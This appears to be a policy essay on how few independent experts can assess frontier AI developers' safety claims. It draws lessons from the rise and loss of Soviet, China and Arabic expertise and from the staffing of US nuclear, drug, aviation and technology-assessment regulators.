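An academic can usually test a released model the way any paying customer can, by sending it prompts and reading the answers. This is enough to find out whether a safeguard resists a known attack, but much less useful for finding out what the model could do without the safeguard. If the public version refuses to discuss a pathogen, the academic can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The developer can tell, because it has a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards.

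Other questions require white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal workings. Reuel and colleagues point out that, without it, outsiders have few ways to find out what was in the training data. Even someone who knows that a certain document was in the data will struggle to establish how it affected the model's behaviour. A model may score well on an ordinary test because it memorised the answers during training, and an outsider who cannot see the data can only look for indirect signs of this.

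Universities and independent bodies also lack the computing power for some checks. Suppose a developer claims that a new training step made its model less deceptive. The cleanest test would be to train two copies, one with the step and one without, and compare them. Only a handful of companies have enough computing power to do that at frontier scale. A university group can run the experiment on a small model, but the result may not hold for a large one. Academics can study the internals of fairly capable models with published weights, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, but they cannot verify a claim about Claude or GPT that way.

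Independent evaluators are better placed than most professors to assess developers because developers sometimes show them unpublished material. But developers can refuse this access, so an academic with the right knowledge may still be unable to get the evidence that would settle a claim.

### Who keeps the developers' record?

Historical expertise needs much less access. Anyone can download a company's old safety policies and compare them with the new ones, but universities and independent bodies lack people whose job is to do this.

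Several projects have covered parts of the record. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) describes a study that scored companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Scores varied between companies and correlated with when each had signed. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has graded developers since 2024. In its 2025 assessment of seven companies, the best overall grade was a C+, and none scored above a D for existential safety planning. Other researchers analysed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and found that it lets the chief executive override safety decisions. METR catalogues the common elements of developers' safety frameworks.

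Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, considers the studies of safety frameworks valuable but calls them "ad hoc efforts by small teams". That description is fair, and relying on ad hoc studies is a practical weakness. A grade from 2025 is out of date once a company rewrites its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so somebody has to follow the company continuously.

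Hardly anyone does this full-time. Among the 45 policy and governance organisations in the September 2025 count, only AI Lab Watch was classed as a watchdog, and it had one staff member. If each of the projects above also occupied one person full-time, the total would be five. Most of them probably took less, but the count may have missed others. "Fewer than ten" is therefore a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It excludes researchers at policy institutes who study company conduct alongside other work.

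Journalists do much of the remaining assessment. Reporters publicised Anthropic's dropped pledge and its unreleased model, but they write when there is news and seldom have time to revisit promises that a company quietly let lapse. Commentators such as Zvi Mowshowitz read developers' safety documents closely, but their knowledge is personal, and no institution would hire a successor if one of them stopped writing.

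Historians and sociologists of science have the best training for the task, since they know how to reconstruct a decision from documents and interviews, but their work often appears long after the events. Wallsten relies partly on a history published in 2008 to describe the failures of the RAND Corporation, the research body that shaped American nuclear strategy. That was sixty years after RAND became independent, which is longer than a regulator can wait. AI companies also keep their internal papers private, so a historian working now would depend on published documents, leaks and former employees.

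### Fourteen scholars

Wallsten proposes a permanent institute of roughly fourteen resident scholars, costing about $12 million a year. He models it on RAND because, he argues, RAND gave officials the concepts they needed to think about nuclear weapons, such as deterrence and second-strike capability. He wants the institute to do the same for AI over a decade or more.

Two of its planned products would add directly to historical expertise: an annual assessment of whether safety frameworks actually constrain developers, and an analysis after each serious failure to establish facts that all sides can use. The scholars would also model competition between developers and prepare scenarios for regulators. Even if only four of the fourteen worked on companies' conduct, they would be a large addition to a field with fewer than ten full-time posts. Wallsten does not list historians among the disciplines,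 although he wants the institute to study how earlier technologies were governed.

He argues that the institute needs no access to models or training data, because its questions concern "actors, incentives, and institutions". The institute would then not have to please the companies to get access, but it could also find out less. Scholars without inside access could compare a company's promises with its publicly known conduct, but they would have known nothing about Anthropic's unreleased model until the company chose to reveal it.

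Funding is a harder problem. Wallsten suggests a $250 million endowment for the institute, funded mostly by two or three frontier developers and one or two foundations. Donors would have no board seats, no veto and no way to take the money back. These rules would protect the institute from later pressure, but they would protect it less while it is being set up. Wallsten himself warns that founders have the most influence at that stage, when they decide who sits on the board and what the mandate covers.

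The proposed running costs aren't extravagant, since GovAI spent almost exactly that much, $11.9 million, in 2025. Wallsten argues against simply expanding such institutes because they rely on short-term grants and have other missions.

### Safety staff inside the developers

It is also unclear how many people the developers employ on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) used a rough estimate of the companies' staffing to suggest that those focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner seats about 300 people, so this suggests a few hundred at most.

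The September 2025 count gave lower figures for technical safety staff: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These are almost certainly too low. At about the same time, one estimate for Google DeepMind's safety team was more than 40. The figures also depend on who counts as safety staff, which could include the engineers who build a company's classifiers, the security staff who protect its weights and the people who ban abusive users, or only those who research misalignment.

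The count includes 480 technical safety people outside the developers and governments and 90 inside the developers, but the 480 are spread across some sixty organisations, and most of them do not assess anyone's models. Anthropic's 40 people work in one company, with access to its models, computers and internal data. METR and Apollo had 50 people between them to examine every developer that gave them access.

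Olson was more concerned about how safety staff compared with the people who make the models more powerful. She thought spending on safety roles looked like "a rounding error" next to spending on that work. If she is right, independent assessors have to examine the output of a much larger workforce than the safety teams alone.

### Is academia a reserve for governments?

Governments with too few assessors could in principle recruit from universities and institutes, or borrow people through fellowships. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for fellowships that took 81 people, and more than 2,000 people were due to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Most of these fellows, however, are early in their careers, and organisations in the field already struggle to find senior researchers to supervise them. An institute that hired 50 of them might have less time for assessment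 for a year or so, because its senior staff would be busy supervising.

Nationality narrows the American pool further. Stanford HAI found that 55% of people who earned PhDs in AI software fields at American universities in 2024 were not US residents. They generally cannot hold jobs that require a security clearance.

Critics often object that academics are not independent because developers and a few foundations pay for their work. This is a serious concern for policy institutes. GovAI names three main funders: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. CSET, a large technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has depended mainly on Open Philanthropy. Several institutes could shrink at once if one foundation changed its priorities, though foundation money does not make a researcher favour the developers.

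GovAI also advises frontier developers on their safety frameworks. This work teaches its researchers a lot about how companies think, which is useful in an assessor. But a researcher who helped improve a framework would be a poor choice to judge whether it is good enough.

The objection is weaker for technical academics. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 of the roughly 2,300 conference papers on AI safety, far more than any other philanthropic funder but only about 5% of the total. Researchers at Google DeepMind appear on 107, at OpenAI on 74 and at Anthropic on 51, so these companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the papers. The share of academics with ties to developers is higher, because author lists do not show consulting work, free computing credits or job offers. Still, most of this research seems to come from people without direct support from a developer or a safety foundation.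 Their main shortcoming as assessors is that they have studied other questions.

Funding and prestige do not guarantee that a university's experts will be available when a government needs them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was among the most influential research groups on the long-term risks of AI, and in 2018 it won a grant of up to £13.3 million. According to Wallsten, the university faculty that oversaw it froze its fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew contracts in 2023, and the institute closed in April 2024. He says the externally funded centre fitted poorly with the university's ordinary governance, though some accounts also mention controversies about its director.

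When a government hires assessors from universities and independent bodies, fewer remain outside government. If Britain's AISI hired 20 of the 31 people METR had in September 2025, METR would lose about two-thirds of its staff, and the total number of people able to check a developer's claims would not change.

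## How did governments build and lose expertise on foreign countries?

The overall supply of assessors grows only if somebody trains more people. The United States faced a similar problem in 1945, when hardly any Americans were experts on the Soviet Union. Over the next twenty years, foundations and the federal government built area studies, the university and government programmes that train specialists in the language, history and politics of one region. Much of that expertise was later lost. The government also drove out its best China specialists in the 1950s, and it had very few Arabic speakers when it needed them after 2001.

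### Two dozen experts on the Soviet Union

The US government employed around two dozen experts on the Soviet Union when Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in March 1946, according to the historian David Engerman's *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy*. Two years later, the new Central Intelligence Agency had 38 Soviet analysts, only 12 of whom spoke any Russian. Universities had little expertise to offer either. In ChinaTalk's *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*, an interview about his book *Know Your Enemy*, Engerman said that Samuel Harper, a leading Russia scholar between the wars, had described the people in the field, himself included, as "freaks and nuts".

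Foundations paid for much of the early growth of Soviet studies. The Rockefeller Foundation supported graduate training at Columbia and elsewhere, and the Ford Foundation set up academic exchanges with the USSR. Government research contracts went almost entirely to Harvard and Columbia. A handful of scholars did most of the organising. For example, Philip Mosely, a historian who had lived in Moscow from 1930 to 1932, advised Ford, chaired the committee that gave out grants for Slavic studies and later advised the federal Office of Education.

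These scholars also had to build basic research tools. Harvard and Columbia struggled even to get Soviet newspapers past American postal inspectors. In 1949 scholars in the field created the *Current Digest of the Soviet Press*, which translated and summarised Soviet articles and was almost the only index to them. Specialists used it to find the Russian originals, and people who knew no Russian could use the translations and summaries.

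The early programmes let émigrés teach the language and talk about culture, but not politics, because their founders doubted that Russians could be objective. When Berkeley hired the historian Nicholas Riasanovsky in 1955, his department chair greeted him by saying that he had voted against the appointment for this reason. The universities were therefore turning away some of the people who knew the country best when they had few other experts.

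The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 brought in much more federal money. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 funded graduate fellowships in foreign languages and a network of area studies centres, and matching funds roughly doubled the value of each grant. Berkeley, Wisconsin, Indiana and Michigan built large programmes. University enrolments in foreign languages doubled between 1958 and 1962, in Spanish as well as Russian. Engerman told ChinaTalk that he doubted the Act could have achieved this if Harvard and Columbia had not already begun to build the field. If he is right, the foundations' earlier spending saved the government several years.

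### Decline before and after 1991

The field began to lose support more than twenty years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Around 1967, the Ford Foundation moved its money from international studies at American universities to universities overseas, and to urban and African-American studies at home.

Political suspicion also did damage, this time on the part of academics. Mosely's generation had served in the Second World War and saw nothing odd about advising both students and the CIA. During the Vietnam War, several scandals revealed how closely universities worked with the defence establishment, and many younger scholars wanted no part in it. Others had no political objection but preferred to write for the journals of their own disciplines, as Engerman notes. Publishing in those journals helped an academic career more than advising diplomats did.

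After 1991 the threat faded as well. *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* (Gerber, 2015), an assessment for the field's professional association, surveyed 44 institutions, of which 36 replied, including most or all of the leading ones. Together, those 36 had 50 political scientists in permanent or tenure-track posts who worked on Russia, and had produced an average of seven PhDs a year in that specialty since 2010. Anthropology, economics, sociology and geography had 44 such academics combined. Economics departments had awarded only four Russia-related PhDs in about five years.

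Gerber attributes much of the weakness in political science to a change in what the discipline rewards. Departments had moved towards formal theory, statistical methods and comparisons between countries, and away from deep knowledge of one place. Area studies centres could do little about this because departments control hiring. When a Russia specialist retired, the department could replace them with someone who studied voting models.

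Jobs were scarce even in the fields that still trained many specialists. Only a quarter of those who had earned doctorates in Slavic studies since 2010 had a tenure-line post, compared with 62% of those who had graduated in the 2000s, though part of that gap exists because the older group had been looking for longer. Federal support was also unreliable. In 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, Congress cut all funding for Title VIII, a programme for research on the region, then restored it at half its previous level.

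Gerber's figures show a small field in 2015, but they don't measure how much it had shrunk, because nobody had made a comparable count in 1991. The evidence of decline is partly opinion. Of the social scientists surveyed, 80% agreed that PhD students in their field had become less interested in Russia. PhD numbers also understate the supply of specialists available to government, which hires many people with master's degrees. The universities awarded about 65 Russia-focused master's degrees a year.

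### The removal of the China specialists

The State Department forced out some of its best China specialists in the early 1950s. During the Chinese civil war, diplomats including John Service and John Paton Davies, who had both grown up in China, reported that the Nationalist government was weak and the Communists were likely to win. After the Communists won in 1949, Senator Joseph McCarthy and others accused these diplomats of disloyalty. The department dismissed Service in 1951, pushed John Carter Vincent into retirement in 1953 and dismissed Davies in 1954. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that Service's dismissal was unlawful, six years after he lost his job.

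Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, blamed these removals for some of his own mistakes in Vietnam. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), he wrote that without such experts he had badly misread China's aims and taken its hostile rhetoric as a sign that it wanted to dominate the region. During the Berlin and Cuban crises, he wrote, President Kennedy could consult Llewellyn Thompson, Charles Bohlen and George Kennan, diplomats who knew the Soviet leadership intimately, but nobody senior in the Pentagon or the State Department knew Southeast Asia as well.

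McNamara had an obvious reason to spread the blame. The removed diplomats were experts on China, not Vietnam, and the government did have some people who understood Vietnam. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, record that Paul Kattenburg, a State Department specialist, suggested an honourable withdrawal at a meeting in August 1963. McNamara was there, and the senior officials rejected the idea. The purge probably made American policy worse, but another expert at that meeting might have had no more success than Kattenburg.

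The purge may also have affected the diplomats who stayed, since they had seen accurate reporting end careers, and a headcount would not show this harm.

### Arabic speakers before 2001 and in Iraq

The government was short of Arabic speakers because few Americans had ever learned the language. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that American colleges and universities had awarded six undergraduate degrees in Arabic in 2002. It also found that before the attacks the FBI had too few translators of Arabic and other important languages, so it had a backlog of untranslated intercepts.

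Students responded quickly to the September 11 attacks by studying Arabic. Surveys by the Modern Language Association show that college enrolments in Arabic rose from about 5,500 in 1998 to 10,600 in 2002 and 24,000 in 2006. But at the end of 2006, more than three years after the invasion of Iraq, the bipartisan Iraq Study Group found that the American embassy in Baghdad had 33 Arabic speakers among its 1,000 staff, of whom six were fluent.

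The panel also reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had fewer than ten analysts with over two years' experience of studying the Iraqi insurgency, because it kept rotating capable analysts to new assignments and training their replacements. The agency had the money and the people, but its career system moved analysts away from the subjects they had learned, so more language students would not have solved the problem.

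### Fewer Americans study China

American study of China has declined even as China has become more important to American policy. The Institute of International Education counted 11,639 American students in China in the 2018–19 academic year and 211 in 2021–22. The pandemic explains most of that drop, but the total was still below 500 a year later. Enrolments in Chinese at American colleges began to fall well before the pandemic, and they dropped from about 61,000 in 2013 to about 46,000 in 2021.

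Political suspicion on both sides also contributed. The US government ended the Fulbright exchange programme with mainland China and Hong Kong in 2020. China restricted access to archives and interviews, and some American students worried that time spent there would make it harder to get a security clearance. That worry especially damages government expertise because it discourages students who want to work in national security from going.

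### Cancelled grants and dismissed analysts

The programmes created in 1958, now known as Title VI, survived until 2025 with support from both parties. In spring 2025 the Education Department disbanded the office that ran them, and that September it cancelled all 228 current grants (Magdó, *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES*, 2026). Around 1,900 students lost language fellowships worth more than $30 million in total. Ohio State's centre for Slavic and East European studies put its own loss at nearly $500,000 a year (CSEEES, *Update on U.S. Department of Education Funds*, 2025).

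The U.S. Department of Education's *Notice of Non-Continuation of Grant Award* (2025) stated that the grants were ending because the programmes were "not a priority of the Administration". The department did not claim that the grantees had performed badly. It gave universities seven days to ask for reconsideration but told them that it had already repurposed the money. The cancellation saved no money that year, because the department moved the whole $85 million appropriation to historically Black colleges and tribal institutions. It could do this because Congress had not specified how to divide the funds.

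Congress restored the funding in early 2026 and required the department to keep enough staff to run the programmes, but the White House budget office withheld most of the money for months. Education Week's *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education* (2026) reports that in September the office announced it was cancelling $70 million of the $85 million, days before the funds were due to expire. This left Congress no time to act. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's spending watchdog, considers cancelling funds this way illegal, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*, the White House said the money funded "woke international education". The Education Department held no competition for the language fellowships in 2026.

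Universities have begun to act as though the money will not return. Magdó reports that some froze or ended teaching posts in less common languages, and that Indiana University has to choose which languages to keep. The University of North Carolina announced that it would close its six area studies centres but, after an outcry, said it was revising the decision.

Washington's research centres suffered too. The Wilson Center, a nonpartisan foreign policy institute, stopped operating after a presidential order in March 2025, according to High North News' *Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order*. Its Russia programme, the Kennan Institute, became an independent think tank. It also suspended a 2025 fellowship competition, according to the Wilson Center's *James H. Billington Fellowship* page.

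The government also dismissed experts it already employed. On 11 July 2025, the State Department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers, according to Bloomberg News' *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). The department fired its top experts on the South China Sea, according to Michigan Public's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025), although most of the people laid off were not regional analysts. The department defended the reorganisation in a CNN story carried by KION, saying that it could now respond faster and that staff in the field had more authority.

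In *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*, Abramson describes the losses in the State Department's intelligence bureau, where he was a senior Russia analyst. The department fired six of his colleagues, including five senior analysts with an average of 15 years' experience. One of the six was the only analyst in the bureau covering US-Russia relations, and another had just become the only one covering Ukrainian politics. The bureau is too small to have a second person on each subject. Abramson resigned soon afterwards, so his departure and the five senior dismissals removed about 95 years of experience. He is an angry witness, and other agencies also study Russia, but his description of who covered what is specific enough that former colleagues could contradict it if it were wrong.

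A shortage of money and a fading threat explain much of the decline in Russian studies after 1991, but neither explains the loss of expertise in 2025, when Russia was at war in Ukraine and the administration called China its main concern.

### How long does it take to train a specialist?

Building expertise on a country takes at least as long as learning its language. The State Department's training school allows 88 weeks of full-time classes for a diplomat to reach a working level in Arabic or Chinese, and about half that for Russian. A diplomat who starts learning Arabic when a crisis begins will need nearly two years to be able to hold a professional conversation, and still won't know much about the country's politics.

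Scholars and senior analysts take far longer to train, about as long as Ford's interest lasted. Someone who entered college in 1958 and took up Russian would have graduated in 1962 and finished a six- or seven-year doctorate in 1968 or 1969, just after Ford had changed its priorities.

| Start of the effort or shortage | What followed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation money for Soviet studies, from about 1946 | Major research for the government by the early 1950s | 4–8 years |
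| National Defense Education Act, 1958 | Enrolments doubled by 1962; new students could finish doctorates from the late 1960s | 4 years for students, about 10 for scholars |
| Removal of the China specialists, 1951–54 | No comparable experts when the US sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965 | More than 10 years |
| Rise in demand for Arabic, 2001 | Six fluent speakers at the Baghdad embassy in 2006 | More than 5 years |

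These delays measure different things, so they give only a rough range. The first is short because scholars such as Mosely already knew Russian and needed only funding and colleagues. The China case is long partly because the United States had no diplomats in mainland China until 1973, so a replacement for Service could not have learned the country as he did. A government that starts with no experts probably needs at least five years to get useful analysts and ten or more to get senior ones.

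### Did the experts improve policy?

The best evidence that expertise on foreign countries helped comes from the early Cold War. Many American politicians believed that the Soviet people were waiting for an outside power to free them. A large Harvard study for the US Air Force concluded that the Soviet system was fairly stable and that invaders would not be welcome. Engerman argues that specialists like Mosely were a moderating influence in the early 1950s, when American rhetoric was at its most aggressive. It is hard to know how much difference they made, because presidents had other reasons to avoid a war with a nuclear power. Still, their advice was sound, and invading in the expectation of a welcome could have been catastrophic.

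Critics mainly fault the field for failing to foresee the Soviet collapse. Its economists also tended to overestimate Soviet production and living standards. Engerman accepted both criticisms in his conversation with ChinaTalk, but he and the economic historian Chris Miller offered several replies.

Miller pointed out that the economists had noticed the slowdown. Projections made in 1975 showed Soviet growth falling over the following decade, so he attributed the failure mostly to those who studied politics. Engerman was less willing to separate the economic analysis from the political. He argued that the inflated figures made it easier to misjudge how serious the political position had become in the 1980s, although a government can survive a weak economy for a long time and no growth rate marks the point at which it falls.

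Experts had considered that the Soviet Union might collapse. Engerman said that forecasts from the 1980s listed outcomes ranging from a return to Stalinism to complete breakdown, then settled on something in the middle. The Soviet Union had muddled through many times, and specialists expected it to do so again. Having considered collapse is only a limited defence of their judgement. The belief that the system was stable had been a valuable correction in 1952, but thirty years later it had become a habit, and the specialists who knew the most history had the most reason to hold it.

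Good analysis also did not always reach non-specialists. By the 1970s, specialists no longer believed that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, but Paul Samuelson kept predicting it in his popular economics textbook, with a later date in each new edition. Engerman thought the economists had become so specialised that they could no longer talk to anyone outside their field. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, suggested that other people had also not wanted to make the effort, and saw the same pattern in current research on China's slowing growth.

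A fair test is whether the experts did better than the people who would have advised the government without them. They probably judged Soviet intentions better in the 1950s and during the Cuban missile crisis. They did little better than anyone else at predicting the Soviet collapse, though it would be unreasonable to judge forty years of work by one forecast.

### What carries over to AI companies

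Governments today have more technical experts on frontier AI (an estimated 65 to 185 in three testing bodies) than the United States had Soviet experts in 1946 (around two dozen). Historical expertise looks worse, with full-time posts outside government estimated at fewer than ten, compared with the CIA's 12 Russian speakers. However, a few companies are a much smaller subject than a superpower, and easier to follow.

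It should also take less time to train someone to follow AI companies than to follow a foreign country, partly because they do not need 88 weeks of language classes. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so a diligent researcher could read most of the public record in months. Governments can also hire people who have already trained frontier models, whereas the CIA could hardly recruit from the Soviet planning ministry. The closest equivalent it had was émigrés, whom the early programmes distrusted for reasons that also apply to a developer's former staff.

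An analyst who learned Russian in 1950 could still use it in 1980, but technical experience with AI models loses much of its value within a few years. A single burst of training, like that of 1958, would therefore do little for technical assessment ten years later. It would do more for historical expertise, which grows as the record gets longer.

Governments also have an advantage with companies that they lacked with the Soviet Union, because a legislature can require a company to open its records. Western economists spent decades trying to correct Soviet statistics because nobody could order Moscow to hand over better ones. Expertise is therefore more valuable than it was in the Soviet case, since an official who knows which records to ask for can, with the right law, get them.

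Expertise on AI developers faces almost the same problem of unstable funding. Congress approved $85 million for language and area studies in 2026, close to AISI's annual budget of £66 million, and the White House cancelled most of the US money in one announcement. Gerber found that large endowments partly shielded the Russia centres at Harvard and Columbia from federal cuts, which supports Wallsten's proposal to endow an institute on frontier AI rather than fund it year by year. But an endowed centre would still depend on university departments to create permanent posts, and no department currently has a reason to hire a specialist in the conduct of AI companies.

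The experience of the Soviet specialists also suggests that AI assessors who have watched a developer get through a dozen incidents without disaster could make the mistake of expecting it to get through the next one. Teams could guard against this by asking one member to argue, for each major assessment, that the next incident will end in disaster.

The easiest idea to copy is the *Current Digest*. An equivalent for AI would collect each developer's system cards, incident reports and every version of its safety policy, and mark what had changed. A few people could build it within a year, and officials who had never followed these companies could start using it immediately.

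## How did governments build and lose technical expertise in other industries?

The United States could only study the Soviet Union from outside, but companies need the US government's permission to run a nuclear reactor, sell a new medicine or put a new airliner into service. The officials who give that permission have a job much like an AI assessor's, because the company knows more about its product than they do and wants their approval. Congress has a related problem when it votes on technologies that few of its members understand. Industry fees helped nearly double the number of American drug reviewers in twelve years. Congress closed its own technology office through a single year's budget.

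### Nuclear power

American expertise on nuclear reactors began inside the government, in the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *History*, the 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The NRC later took over safety regulation.

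The Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of people who understood reactors, but its jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted. During the 1960s, critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even supporters of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should do the two jobs, and Congress abolished the old Commission. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department, date the opening of the two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. About 1,970 regulatory staff moved to the NRC. Another 6,320 people and the national laboratories moved to a research agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Having a separate safety agency was not enough to prevent the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania four years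 after the split.

The NRC grew well beyond its original size. Its 2018 budget paid for about 3,190 full-time staff, fewer than it had around 2010, when it expected applications for many new reactors. In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, the NRC asks for 2,606, 18% fewer than in 2018 and 7% fewer than in 2026.

Departures from the NRC have accelerated. Slides from the NRC (2026) show that 249 people left in 2024 and 387, about 14% of the staff, left in 2025. Resignations rose from 57 to 160 and retirements from 117 to 195. Only 22 of the 2025 departures were involuntary. Another 182 people left between January and early April 2026. Of these, 144 retired, and the agency probably lost more experience with each retirement than with each resignation.

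The NRC has replaced few of the people who left. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports nuclear power, counted 63 new staff in 2025. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). His figure for departures is somewhat lower than the one in the agency's slides, but on either count at least eight people left for each one who joined. Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) described the number of senior vacancies in 2025 as unprecedented, though the NRC had filled several of the most important ones by January 2026.

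The administration wants many more reactors, and Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025) reported an administration official's statement that November that the NRC would have to grow to license them. Five months later, the agency asked for 196 fewer staff, a reduction it attributes to faster procedures and changes in workload. But in the same document it predicts that hiring will get harder over the next five years and that it will need more technical staff. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that some senators doubted that a smaller NRC could keep up its standards. It is too early to tell whether they were right.

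### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug is safe and effective, mostly based on trials the manufacturer ran. It employs doctors, chemists, statisticians and other scientists to check that evidence, but by the 1980s it had too few. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the FDA took an average of about two and a half years to review and approve a drug between 1980 and 1992. Drug companies, AIDS activists and other patient groups complained about the delay.

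*PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, Woodcock and Junod's history of FDA user fees, explains that federal officials had considered charging companies for reviewing their drugs since the 1950s. Congress finally passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The fees came on top of the FDA's ordinary budget, and Congress set them high enough to pay for roughly 600 more staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines for its reviews. By 2001 a company paid about $310,000 for each application.

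The number of FDA staff who reviewed new drugs rose from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004 (FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*). The Congressional Research Service found that the average approval took more than 30 months in six of the eight years before user fees began. Between 1993 and 1996, the average was 20.8 months, and the FDA approved an average of 32 drugs a year, up from 24.

The new reviewers probably did not cause all of this improvement. The average fell below 20 months in the second year of the fees, when many recruits were still new, so the deadlines must have helped too. Some of the extra approvals may also have come from clearing old applications, since the yearly total varied from 22 in 1994 to 53 in 1996. Still, it would have been hard to meet the deadlines for long without more people.

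The deadlines also increased reviewers' workload after Congress shortened them in 1997. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) that the fee programme had contributed to more reviewers leaving and less training for those who stayed. Some reviewers may have skipped training to meet the deadlines. The FDA also had a smaller share of its money left for other work.

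GAO also found that companies had withdrawn a higher percentage of new drugs for safety reasons since 1992, but the size of the increase depended on which years it compared. Critics took the withdrawals as evidence that the FDA had become careless. They could be right, but withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs can change the rate a great deal. GAO recommended that the FDA monitor drugs better once they were on sale, and the FDA planned to spend $71 million of its fees on this over five years.

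In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It promised to spare the drug reviewers, but they depend on the people who run their computers, libraries and hiring.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must determine whether new aircraft designs are safe, but it has never employed enough engineers to check every part. Under a programme that Congress requires, it delegates some of the certification to the manufacturers. Boeing employees, for example, check Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. Delegation saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best, and American airlines had a very good safety record under it for many years.

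Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the flight-control software MCAS. Inquiries found that the FAA had sometimes lacked knowledge and at other times ignored what it knew.

Boeing was responsible for much of the FAA's ignorance about MCAS. According to preliminary findings of the House Transportation Committee, reported by Good Morning America, Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down how new the software was to avoid closer scrutiny and extra training for pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators convened by the FAA, concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently.

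In other cases the FAA's engineers understood the problem, but their managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to the committee's final report (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). Hiring more engineers would not have fixed this, since the managers could have overruled them too.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the final report, which found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve. The report's best argument against his view, which Good Morning America quoted, was that the aircraft had complied with the rules and still crashed twice in less than five months. Regulators need more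 expertise to notice a danger the rules don't cover than to check compliance.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020, but the Senate Commerce Committee later published whistleblowers' accounts of the same pressures. One whistleblower had to test General Electric's engines on the FAA's behalf while he was responsible for getting them ready to pass. When the committee wrote its report, the FAA office that oversees Boeing was still investigating undue pressure on the employees who did the FAA's work.

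### Congress and its technology office

In the early 1960s, members of Congress worried that they could not judge the technologies they were paying for. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963 that members had to "take a great deal on faith". The same year, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who had proposed a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to solve this problem. The Congressional Research Service's history of the agency, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, includes both speeches.

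The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in January 1974 and had 42 staff in its first year. Its board had six senators and six representatives, with each party holding half the seats in each group. The chairs of congressional committees requested most of its studies, which set out options without recommending one. Its staff included physicists and practising doctors, but the office drew much of its expertise from outside. In some years as many as 1,500 people from universities, industry and elsewhere advised it or attended its workshops, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). It produced about 750 publications in all.

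OTA could not test anything itself, because the law barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities. Its full reports could take 18 months or more, and even its supporters complained that some arrived after Congress had decided. An office that slow would be little use for assessing an AI model today, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only two months after Opus 5. It would be better suited to long-term questions, such as whether a safety policy has constrained a developer over several years.

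OTA made enemies in the 1980s by casting doubt on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan. Three outside reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended the study, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". The dispute cannot have been the main reason for OTA's closure, which came several years later, but many Republicans continued to distrust the office.

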